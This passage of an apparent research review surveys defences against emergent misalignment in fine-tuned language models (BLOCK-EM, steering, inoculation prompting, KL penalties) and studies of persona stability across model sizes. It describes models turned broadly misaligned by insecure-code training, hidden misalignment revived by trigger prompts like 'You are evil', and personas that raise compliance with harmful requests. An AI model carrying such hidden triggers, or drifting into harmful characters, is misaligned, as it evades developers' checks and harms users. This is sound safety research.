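Inoculation prompting uses the same idea as preventative steering, but supplies the trait through an instruction, which the developer removes before deployment. KL regularisation requires no knowledge of the trait. It adds λ · D_KL to the training loss, where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the model being trained and those of the original model. But if the developer computes the divergence on the training data, as in the comparison below, the penalty opposes wanted changes as well as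 unwanted ones.

BLOCK-EM outperformed all four. On average across the six domains, it reduced misalignment more for a given loss of the narrow behaviour, and this held across a range of strengths. With KL regularisation, models typically lost more of the narrow behaviour for a similar gain in safety. BLOCK-EM's developers ran these tests, and each defence depends heavily on its settings, so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

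### Independent comparisons

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several of the same defences. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice, with one run for each combination of defence and dataset. These are averages across the four datasets, calculated from their results. The last column compares the narrow misbehaviour that remained with its rate after ordinary fine-tuning:

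| Defence | Reduction in broad misalignment | Narrow misbehaviour kept |
|---|---|---|
| Preventative steering | 97% | 53% |
| Selected benign examples | 94% | 102% |
| KL regularisation | 92% | 49% |
| Inoculation prompting | 42% | 93% |
| Penalty on changes to all activations | 2% | 101% |

The method in the last row is the most similar to BLOCK-EM, since it penalises the squared distance from the original model's activations at every fifth layer. It barely affected either behaviour, so the penalty may have been too weak.

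Kaczér and colleagues favour the second method in the table, which adds ordinary examples equal to 5 per cent of the training data. They choose examples that misaligned models find much less likely than the aligned model does. If an example's average loss per token is 1.5 in the misaligned models and 1.0 in the aligned one, it scores about (1.5 − 1.0)/1.0 = 0.5. They add the highest-scoring examples to the training data but discard refusals, because including them made answers to general questions less coherent. The method needs some misaligned models for the scoring, but no SAE or access to activations.

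KL regularisation also interfered with learning a harmless task, an invented form of algebra in which the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division trade meanings. Accuracy stayed at or near zero, compared with 30 to 38 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning. The task requires answers to which the original model assigns very low probability, and the KL penalty penalises the fine-tuned model for moving away from those probabilities. KL regularisation did not have this effect on questions in Faroese, a language in which the model initially had little ability.

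Preventative steering failed badly in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Without steering, training on school mathematics raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 66 to 91 per cent. With a strong "evil" vector added, accuracy fell to 38 per cent. Inoculation prompting caused no such loss. Steering may cause it by spoiling the attempts the model has to learn from.

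Preventative steering may also be less reliable when the training data directly demonstrate the unwanted trait. When Tang and colleagues trained models to hallucinate, preventative steering left hallucination scores at 70 to 95 per cent even at the highest strength.

### Does a narrow task make a fair test?

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) object to tests in which the wanted behaviour is narrow and the unwanted one broad. A method that stops a model from generalising at all would do well on such tests, though developers usually want useful lessons to generalise. Instead, they gave each training set a desired trait and an undesired one, both of which could generalise to new subjects. In one case, they translated reckless advice about extreme sports into French, and the model had to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned.

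Across nine such cases, KL regularisation performed worst of the four existing defences, even at the best of three strengths for each case, although it had worked well against misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B. This fits the objection, because here the researchers computed the penalty on unrelated text, which discouraged the model from carrying either trait over to that text. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering offered the best trade-offs of the four, followed by projection. However, the confidence intervals were wide and results varied greatly between cases.

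Riché and colleagues also propose a defence in which they train a LoRA adapter on the undesired trait alone, keep it attached but frozen while a second adapter learns the task, and then discard the first adapter. This works on traits that no prompt can induce. For example, the frozen adapter stopped a model from learning to write in a cipher it did not yet know, which inoculation prompting failed to do.

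Neither of these comparisons includes BLOCK-EM, so the evidence for its advantage comes only from the original paper. That paper used only the kind of test that Riché and colleagues object to. Their objection applies less strongly to a penalty on 20 particular latents than to a penalty on every prediction, but the experiments do not show whether a useful trait could still spread.

A defence can also pass the usual tests but leave misalignment that a simple prompt can bring out. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained on insecure code with an instruction to be evil behaved well under ordinary system prompts. The prompt "You are evil" brought the misalignment back, and even a prompt about writing secure code did so to some extent. *Conditional misalignment* found that prompts resembling the inoculation instruction can act as triggers even when they mean the opposite.

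Benign examples can hide misalignment in the same way. In *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code mixed with 10 per cent benign conversations gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent when a system prompt made the answer look like code. Selecting the benign examples as Kaczér and colleagues recommend, which was not done here, might have helped. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test BLOCK-EM with such prompts, so its low rates could also hide conditional misalignment.

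### Why misalignment returns

The main BLOCK-EM results come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. After two passes at a strength of 3,000, it had reached about 32 per cent. The penalty itself stayed near zero throughout, so the selected latents had not just become active again. The researchers considered three explanations:

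| Explanation | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Training changed what the SAE latents represent | Check how well the SAE still reconstructs the activations | Reconstruction stayed good |
| Layers after layer 20 learned to work around the penalty | Freeze those layers during the longer training | Misalignment still returned |
| Earlier layers began to use other directions at layer 20 | Search the newly misaligned model for more causal latents and penalise those too | The search found some, and misalignment fell |

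The first test is weak because an SAE can describe the activations accurately even if a particular latent no longer affects later layers. Steering the newly misaligned model along the original 20 latents would have been a more direct test, but the researchers reused the scores from their first search.

Freezing the later layers gives better evidence, because frozen layers cannot learn a way around the penalty. But it shows only that changes in those layers are not necessary. They might still contribute when the layers are not frozen.

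To locate the problem more closely, Ustaomeroglu and Qu copied activations from the original model into the newly misaligned one. Replacing the layer-20 activation of every token as the model generated it eliminated misalignment without making any answers incoherent. The later layers were unchanged, so they needed something from layer 20 to produce the behaviour. The experiment does not identify what they needed, because it replaced the whole activation rather than just a few directions.

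In another experiment, the researchers copied activations only while the model read the prompt. Copying at earlier layers reduced misalignment more than copying at later ones, which they treat as weak evidence that the earlier layers are responsible. Copying at an early layer also affects every later layer, so it would probably have had a larger effect even if the earlier layers were not responsible.

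The search for new latents supports the third explanation most directly. Running the three-stage selection on the newly misaligned model yielded 20 latents at layer 20. Their average score was 14 points, compared with 24 for the original set. The model therefore had other directions that could produce and repair misalignment, though less effectively. Penalising a combined set of 100 latents kept misalignment consistently lower during long training.

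That last comparison changes the number of latents as well as their source. In the shorter runs, larger sets generally suppressed misalignment more, and the source of the latents made little difference between sets of the same size. The improvement may therefore come from penalising five times as many latents, rather than from finding the ones the model had switched to.

A small example shows why such rerouting would take time. Suppose that later layers compute a harmful signal h₁ + 0.2h₂ from two directions at layer 20. Gradient descent changes each coordinate in proportion to its weight, so a small step that raises h₁ by 1 raises h₂ by 0.2, and the signal grows by 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.04. If a penalty holds h₁ fixed, the same step raises the signal by only 0.04. The model then needs 26 times as many steps to produce the same signal, but it can still do so as long as a stronger signal lowers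 the training loss.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that misalignment in most cases rose as the training loss fell. Stopping training early is therefore an alternative to penalising features, and it requires no knowledge of what those features are. In seven runs from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that became misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the skill of writing insecure code (range 75 to 100 per cent) by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. However, the developer has to test for misalignment at each checkpoint to know when to stop.

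### Can a small set of features govern misalignment?

The evidence suggests that, in a short training run, a fairly small set of latents accounts for most of the broad misalignment, though no single latent does. As Ustaomeroglu and Qu increased the number of penalised latents from 1 to 20, misalignment fell, with a sharp drop at around 13. Penalising only the three latents added between 10 and 13 had little effect, so the drop depended on penalising enough latents at once.

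However, the return of misalignment implies that the model does not need this set of latents to become misaligned. Training seems to use them first, probably because they already have strong effects on later layers, but other directions can take over when they are penalised. Penalising a larger set might block more of these alternatives, but large sets combined with strong penalties made training unstable. The number of latents that would have to be penalised to prevent misalignment permanently is unknown, and it could be too large to describe fairly as "a small set of features".

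Evidence about whether different kinds of harmful data share a mechanism also conflicts. The latents selected using financial advice protected models trained on vulnerable code, which suggests a common part. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) took a misalignment direction from an Olmo model trained on insecure code and projected it out of the same base model trained on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose significantly, whereas projecting out the medical model's own direction reduced it. This does not contradict the BLOCK-EM result, because the experiment removed one direction after training, while BLOCK-EM penalised 20 latents during training. But it does suggest that success with one set of latents in one model does not prove a universal mechanism.

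The result may also apply less to other training methods, because Ustaomeroglu and Qu used LoRA throughout. In Qwen2.5-32B, Drake and Eberstadt found that LoRA training on insecure code moved activations towards the misaligned persona. Training all the weights moved them slightly away from it, by a similar amount whether the code was insecure or secure. A penalty that applies only when training strengthens such a persona would have much less to penalise when all the weights are trained.

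## Do more capable models hold a persona less stably?

The methods in the last two sections aim to stop fine-tuning from changing a model's character. They would need to be more effective with each new generation if models' characters became less stable as capability increased. Published results on this conflict. One study found that larger models drift more in conversation, several found that larger models are steadier, and a trade article reported that larger models are easier to push into a role. Much of the conflict arises because researchers use "stability" to mean different quantities and compare models that differ in more than one kind of capability.

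### Four measures of stability

| Measure | What the researchers change | What a stable model does |
|---|---|---|
| Variation across rewordings | The wording, order or format of the questions | Gives the same answers |
| Drift | The length of the conversation | Gives the same answers late as it did early |
| Fidelity | The conversation or task around an assigned character | Stays in character |
| Susceptibility | The persona in the prompt | Keeps close to its usual answers |

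Fidelity and low susceptibility conflict. A model that ignores persona prompts has low susceptibility, so it looks stable on that measure, but for the same reason it cannot stay faithful to an assigned character.

An invented example shows how a larger model can be steadier by default and also easier to move on request. Two models rate the statement "I enjoy an argument" from 1 to 5, in four different wordings:

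| Model | No persona | As a barrister | As a monk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2, 4, 2, 4 | 3, 5, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 1, 3 |
| Larger | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Both models average 3 without a persona. Rewording the statement changes the smaller model's answer by 2 points but not the larger model's. Assigning a persona changes the smaller model's average by 1 point and the larger model's by 2. A developer who wants a chatbot to stay in a role would prefer the larger model, but one who worries that users will talk the chatbot into a different role might prefer the smaller one.

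"More capable" is just as ambiguous. A more capable model may have more parameters, belong to a newer generation, write out its reasoning before answering, or have had extra training in a skill such as mathematics. A new release often differs from its predecessor in all of these ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference affects persona stability.

### Rewording and reordering questions

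*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on rewording. The researchers gave models two human personality questionnaires with 71 statements in total, one covering the Big Five traits and the other Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The models rated from 1 to 5 how well each statement described them, and the researchers repeated the questionnaires with the statements in 250 random orders.

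Larger models gave less variable answers, but even above 400 billion parameters, the standard deviation of a model's answers to the same question stayed above 0.3. The project covered at least 25 models with 1 to 685 billion parameters, but it used several of the largest only in its experiments on reasoning. The comparison of sizes therefore includes 23 models, of which only four have more than 50 billion parameters and only one has more than 400 billion.

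A standard deviation of 0.3 is fairly small. A model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 once has this spread. Tosato and colleagues warn that answers two or three standard deviations from the average could appear as sudden shifts in behaviour, but three standard deviations here is only 0.9, less than one step on the scale. Because 0.3 is an average across questions, the answers to a few questions could still vary widely.

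Part of the improvement with size may also reflect where the answers fall on the scale. Larger models described themselves as more open, conscientious, extraverted and agreeable, and as less neurotic and manipulative, often to a degree outside the typical human range. Answers near the end of a scale have less room to vary. If the average answer is m on a scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation can be at most

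√((5 − m)(m − 1)).

On a 1-to-5 scale, the largest possible standard deviation is 2 when the average is 3, but only about 0.62 when the average is 4.9. Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that such ceiling effects could make larger models look steadier than they are.

Paraphrasing the statements instead of only reordering them raised the variation significantly in the four models above 50 billion parameters but not in the smaller ones. The larger models started with less variation and had more room to get worse, so this result does not show that they vary more than smaller models when someone rewords a question. Rewriting the questionnaires to suit language models, for example by replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", left the variation about the same, so the questionnaires' human subject matter does not explain it.

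Guerra-Solano and Li measured how reliably models answer factual and social questions while playing a persona. Their paper has the same title, *Persona Non Grata*, as the separate study of refusals by Li, Yang and colleagues. They gave five models 41 personas, such as a lawyer or a religious person, and about 5,000 multiple-choice questions. They repeated the test in 48 settings with different combinations of persona prompt, question format and temperature (a higher temperature makes the choice of each token more random).

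| Model | Average accuracy | Average difference in accuracy between two settings | Instability of the ranking of personas | Correct answers not shared by all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.1% | 3.7 points | 18.8 | 99.96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 3.0 points | 5.8 | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43.7% | 6.6 points | 14.3 | 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.8% | 1.0 points | 4.5 | 57.7% |
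| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.7% | 1.6 points | 4.8 | 52.8% |

The ranking column shows how much the personas' accuracy ranking changes across settings, giving more weight to those where the personas differ most. The last column shows the share of questions that a model answered correctly in some of the 48 settings but not all, out of those it answered correctly in at least one.

Size clearly helped up to 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the only comparison beyond that size, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did slightly worse than the 7-billion one on two of the three instability measures. The last column also depends heavily on knowledge, because a model that guesses at random will almost never get the same question right 48 times in a row, however stable its persona. These results show that larger models are more dependable while playing a persona, but they don't show that the persona itself is steadier.

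Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, found no effect of size on a related measure. They had 15 models play 100 personas and answer 30 questions from a standard questionnaire about moral values, repeating each question ten times for each persona. Their measure of robustness is

R = 1 / σ̄,

where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the repeated answers, averaged over personas and questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 108, which means that its answers typically varied by 0.009 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The lowest scores were about 3.3, or 0.30 points. The developer's model family explained 96 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of R.

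The 33-fold gap between the highest and lowest scores is partly due to running the models at a low temperature, 0.1. Costa and colleagues found that in OpenAI's models, R rises steeply and the differences between models grow as the temperature approaches zero. They suggest that post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, determines robustness. This is plausible, but model families also differ in pretraining data and architecture, and the study did not vary these separately.

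The two results on size conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different methods. Tosato and colleagues compared open models across a very wide range of sizes, starting at 1 billion parameters, and changed the order of the questions. Costa and colleagues mostly compared neighbouring sizes of commercial models and repeated identical questions. *Principled Personas* (2025), which fitted regressions across models and tasks, likewise concluded that size alone does not reliably improve robustness or some kinds of fidelity.

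### Long conversations

The main evidence that larger models are less stable comes from *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had two copies of the same model discuss 36 personal themes, such as friendship, regrets and childhood, which psychologists had used to bring strangers closer together. After 12, 24 and 36 themes, each copy answered 14 questionnaires on its personality, relationships, motivation and emotions. The researchers did this 20 times for each of nine models and counted a score as stable if it did not change significantly between the three rounds of questionnaires.

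Adding up their results gives the number of stable scores out of 40:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 23 (8B) | 6 (70B), 7 (405B) |
| Mixtral | 27 (8x7B) | 19 (8x22B) |
| Qwen 2 | 20 (7B) | 16 (72B) |

GPT-3.5 Turbo had 7 stable scores and GPT-4o had 5, though OpenAI has not disclosed their sizes. The smallest model was the most stable in every open family, but stability fell sharply in the larger models only in Llama, where it barely changed between 70 and 405 billion parameters.

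The smaller models' scores often stayed stable because the models did not take part. They replied that, as an AI, they had no childhood or regrets, or they explained the theme in general terms. Larger models joined in and invented details about their own lives. Choi and colleagues suggest that these details became part of the conversation and changed the later answers. The researchers had given the models no persona, but the larger ones arguably departed from the default assistant, much as Qwen did when Lu and colleagues pushed it away from the Assistant Axis and it invented a birthplace.

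Assigning a persona helped in one of the two models tested. Llama 405B went from 7 stable scores to 16 with outgoing, goal-oriented personas and to 10 with emotionally sensitive ones. GPT-4o went from 5 to 2 with the outgoing personas and to 6 with the sensitive ones. At least for Llama, some of the drift may have come from answering personal questions without an assigned identity to base the answers on.

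The definition of a stable score also favours noisy models. Suppose a trait score rises by an average of 0.3 across 20 conversations. If the change has a standard deviation of 0.3 between conversations, the average is about 4.5 standard errors from zero, and a statistical test will detect it. If the standard deviation is 1.5, the same average is only 0.9 standard errors from zero, and the score counts as stable. Smaller models tend to give more variable answers, as Tosato and colleagues found, so they could be counted as stable more often even if they drifted as far as larger ones. Comparing the average size of the change in each model would have avoided this problem.

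Talking to a copy of itself may also affect a model in ways that talking to a person does not. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on controversial topics and represented each reply as a vector. Debates between two copies of the same model started out alike but ended in a region characteristic of that model. When two different models debated, each moved towards the other, but by different amounts. Claude Haiku changed little and drew its partners towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easy to influence. Both are small models within their series, which suggests that something other than size also matters, although the study was not designed to test size.

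Tosato and colleagues found almost the reverse of what Choi and colleagues did. When a model could see its earlier answers to the questionnaire, variation rose sharply in models below 50 billion parameters and fell in the four larger ones. But the history in Tosato's experiment was a list of the model's own ratings, which a capable model can use to stay consistent, whereas the history in Choi's was a long personal conversation, which gave a capable model more material to build a new character from. Larger models may make more use of whatever the context contains, which would produce consistency in Tosato's experiment and drift in Choi's.

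### Keeping an assigned character

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested how faithfully models keep a persona in conversations of more than 100 rounds, longer than almost any real conversation with a chatbot. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt and the computer HAL 9000. The user asked about the character's life and opinions in half the conversations, and for help with ordinary tasks, such as planning a trip to Lyon, in the other half. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and added test questions there, so they could measure the effect of length without generating a new conversation for each question.

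Models gradually lost the character's knowledge, style and consistency, especially when they were helping with tasks. Their personality scores moved from the character's towards those of the same model with no persona. The number of word patterns that distinguished in-character replies from ordinary ones also fell by about 41 per cent by the end of the conversations. Even the longest conversations fitted within the models' context windows, so the original instructions were never cut off.

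Larger models lost less of the character between the first and last rounds, and the effect of size held in a regression that accounted for model family and persona. Even the largest models lost a significant amount. The evidence on size comes mainly from three families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron), each with one smaller and one larger model. The seventh model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had no counterpart of a different size.

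Whether this counts as instability depends on whether the assigned persona or the default one matters. A model that stops playing Lestat and returns to its default assistant persona has failed to keep the assigned character, but the change can make it safer. Models playing a character were more likely than usual to answer harmful requests at the start of a conversation, and they refused more of them as it went on. In one case, Gemma 3 27B initially answered a question about causing pain, speaking as Lestat, but refused it after 102 rounds. In the interview-style conversations, though, the models also refused more harmless requests.

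Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models stay in a role better, which is compatible with Choi and colleagues' finding that larger models are more willing to take one on. A developer of a tutoring system would welcome both findings. Someone trying to stop users from replacing the assistant with a harmful character would see the same persistence as a risk, because a larger model might also hold on to that character for longer. Luz de Araujo and colleagues did not test characters that users introduce partway through a conversation.

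### Do larger models respond more to persona prompts?

A trade article by Vicente, *When Your AI Assistant Starts Playing a Role*, states that within a model family, larger models shift their moral judgements more when given a persona. It attributes this to more capable models being better role-players, since they can infer what a character would value. The claim comes from the moral questionnaire study, which Vicente worked on, but the paper on that study is much more cautious.

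Costa and colleagues measured susceptibility by averaging each persona's answers to a question, calculating the standard deviation of these averages across personas, and then averaging the standard deviations over the questions. For the single statement in the invented example, susceptibility is 1 for the smaller model and 2 for the larger, counting only the barrister and the monk. The real models' scores were much closer together, between about 0.66 and 1.04. Within a series, susceptibility rose by an average of 0.056 with each step up in size, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

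This analysis had little power to detect an effect. Developers do not publish the sizes of many of these models, so the researchers ranked the models within each series, which left only eight steps between adjacent models. One of these steps, from DeepSeek V3 to V3.1, is to a newer version rather than a larger model. The data are compatible with either a modest increase in susceptibility with size or no increase, so they do not support the article's unqualified statement.

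The paper provides good evidence that robustness and susceptibility should be treated as separate measures. Their correlation across the 15 models was about −0.03, so how consistently a model answers as one persona is almost no help in predicting how far its answers move when the persona changes.

There is clearer evidence of an effect of size in models that process both images and text. *Persona Lenses* (2026) gave such models personas with opposing interests and measured how differently they behaved on web pages made for the experiment. The difference between personas rose sharply from 4 to 32 billion parameters:

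| Interest | 4B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 0.076 | 0.296 |
| Fashion | 0.039 | 0.196 |
| Finance | 0.019 | 0.308 |

Removing the topic names from the pages reduced this effect by about 70 per cent in the 32B model. The model may therefore have relied largely on matching words in the persona to words on the page, which is simpler than reasoning about what a particular person would want.

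Results from steering are more mixed than those from prompting. Chen and colleagues found that steering's effect on reasoning nearly vanished in their largest Qwen model, though its effect on instruction-following did not. None of these studies compared how easily a persona prompt can make large and small models abandon a refusal, which is the susceptibility that matters most for safety.

### Newer generations and risky choices

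*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) compared model generations as well as sizes, though it measured attitudes to risk instead of personality. Each model chose between a 50 per cent chance of 20 tokens (points in a game) and a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15. The paper estimated the guaranteed amount at which the model was indifferent between the two. The estimate should be about 9.5 for a model that chooses only by average outcome, because it switches from the gamble to the guaranteed amount between 9 and 10.

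Across 15 OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, newer and larger models generally gave more stable answers, both when the researchers repeated a prompt and when they changed its format, with a few exceptions among the smaller versions. The full-sized models also became less cautious, with the indifference point rising from 7.57 in GPT-4.1 to 9.29 in GPT-5.1 and 9.49 in GPT-5.6.

Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that these two trends have a common cause. Newer models may increasingly calculate the average outcome, which gives the same result regardless of how the question is worded. Older models came closer to the average outcome when they saw all the options together or explained their reasoning first, both of which make the calculation easier. If this explanation is right, the models became steadier because they learned a procedure, not necessarily because their character became more stable.

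Other scenarios in the study support a broader version of this idea. Rewording barely changed the models' choices when a bad outcome had a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing, even though the models were not maximising the average outcome. It had a much larger effect when the bad outcome was only a lower quantity, such as fewer trips, and nothing indicated how much caution was appropriate. Models seem to be stable when one rule clearly applies, which is not the case for many questions about personality.

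Claude Opus 5 was an exception to the trend towards stability. The standard deviation of its indifference point was 0.31 tokens, compared with at most 0.034 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Showing the options separately instead of together moved that point by 1.46 tokens, but did not affect the other three models. Higher values mean more variation, so Opus 5 was the least stable of the four by these measures, although the paper's text describes it as the most stable. The comparison used each provider's default reasoning settings, which may not be equivalent.

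Stability under rewording also did not carry over to larger changes. When the average value of a gamble rose from 10 dollars to 10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from neutral to giving up roughly 8 per cent of the expected value to avoid risk, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10 to 24 per cent. Two less advanced models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4 per cent of neutral throughout. This sensitivity is not necessarily a fault, since it may be sensible to take more care with larger sums. But a newer model can therefore be steadier in a narrow test and still change more across situations.

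### Reasoning before answering

Tosato and colleagues found that, in most of their tests, models answered the personality questionnaires less consistently when they reasoned more. Answers varied more when the GPT-OSS models used more reasoning effort, and reasoning versions of Qwen 3, DeepSeek and Claude varied more than non-reasoning versions. With more reasoning, most of the GPT-OSS and Qwen models also assigned higher probabilities to the answers they gave, even though those answers differed more between runs.

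The researchers attribute this to the model justifying its ratings differently from run to run. It might write in one run that it points out mistakes and conclude that it is critical, then write in another that it does so politely and conclude that it is not. Once it has written the argument, the rating follows with little uncertainty.

The design may have contributed to the result. These experiments ran at a temperature of 0.6, which introduces random choices, whereas the comparison of sizes used a temperature of zero. The reasoning and non-reasoning versions ran at the same temperature, but a one-digit rating involves only one random choice, while a long argument involves hundreds, so early differences can grow. Users still face this variation, since they normally run models with some randomness, but it is weaker evidence about whether reasoning undermines the model's underlying character.

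In the risk experiments, an older GPT model came closer to the calculated answer when it explained its reasoning. On a question such as whether it "tends to find fault with others", there is nothing to calculate, and reasoning can lead to different answers. Reasoning may therefore make a model's behaviour more stable when a question has a definite answer and less stable when it does not. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of question in the same models with the same settings.

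### Does training for a skill change the persona?

All comparisons so far are between finished models that differ in several ways. To show that gaining a capability weakens a persona, researchers would have to measure the persona before and after training the same model in that capability.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, come close with seven pairs of open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair consists of a pretrained model and a version that developers had trained further to follow instructions. The researchers changed one attribute in a persona prompt, such as tolerance for risk, and measured how the model's preference between answers A and B changed. If z is the log-odds of A, ln(p(A)/p(B)), the effect of the attribute is

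d = z(first persona) − z(second persona).

For example, suppose a pretrained model chooses A 50 per cent of the time when playing a cautious person and 73 per cent of the time when playing a risk-taker. The log-odds are 0 and about 1, so d is about 1. If training triples d and leaves the cautious answer unchanged, the risk-taker's log-odds rise to about 3, which is a probability of 95 per cent.

Across the seven pairs, the average size of the effects after training ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times its original value, so training often, but not always, makes models much more responsive to personas. Some of the increase may reflect greater overall confidence, because a model that gives more extreme probabilities for every question will also show larger differences between personas.

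Confidence cannot explain all of the changes, because they were uneven. In OLMo-3, the first stage of training, on example responses, strengthened the attribute's effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task but weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds of task. Zhou and colleagues tested whether such differences were systematic by fitting a separate multiplier for each combination to predict answers to new questions. In OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, these predictions were significantly better than those from a single multiplier, though the improvement was modest.

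The later stage, which trained models on preferences between pairs of answers, mostly turned persona effects up or down together, whereas learning from example responses in the earlier stage changed their pattern. In the three model families with data on both stages, multiplying all the effects by a single number removed 69 to 78 per cent of the error from assuming no change in the preference stage, compared with 3 to 37 per cent in the earlier one. The pattern from one model rarely helped to predict another's, which is a reason not to generalise from a single family.

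These stages taught the models to follow instructions and give preferred answers, so any gain in capability came alongside deliberate training of the assistant's behaviour. The study also measured susceptibility, not drift or fidelity. It shows that further training can change how strongly a model responds to a persona, but not whether capability caused the change.

The two DeepSeek models in the personality experiments, V3 and R1, offer another partial comparison. They are the same size, but R1 is a reasoning model, and its answers varied more than V3's. R1 also wrote out its reasoning during the test, so the difference could come from its training or from the reasoning text.

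Training on a neutral task can apparently affect representations related to character. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Han, Chalmers and Izmailov used reinforcement learning to train a model on a maze with no emotional content. The training used an existing direction that represents how well the model is doing relative to its goals. Steering along that direction changed the sentiment of the model's replies, its confidence and its refusals of harmless requests. It is therefore plausible that learning a skill can alter a persona, but the result does not show whether the persona became less stable.

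Jhaveri and colleagues expect capability to have the opposite effect. They argue that long tasks reward models for responding to setbacks consistently, and they cite evidence that larger models have more coherent preferences. They accept that current models still drift in long sessions. If their argument is right, training for long tasks might make a character firmer. The character might also become easier to replace if capable models are better role-players, and the invented example showed that both could be true.

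None of these studies isolates the effect of training in a skill such as mathematics or programming, so they don't test whether gaining such a skill makes a persona less stable. A controlled experiment could train copies of one chat model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, saving checkpoints along the way. Other copies would receive equally large updates from rewards unrelated to correct answers, to show how reinforcement learning alone affects the persona. The researchers would measure all four kinds of stability at each checkpoint, with written reasoning both on and off, and repeat the training with several random seeds. If stability fell only in the copies that became better at mathematics, the skill would probably be the cause, whereas an equal fall in both groups would more likely come from the additional training.
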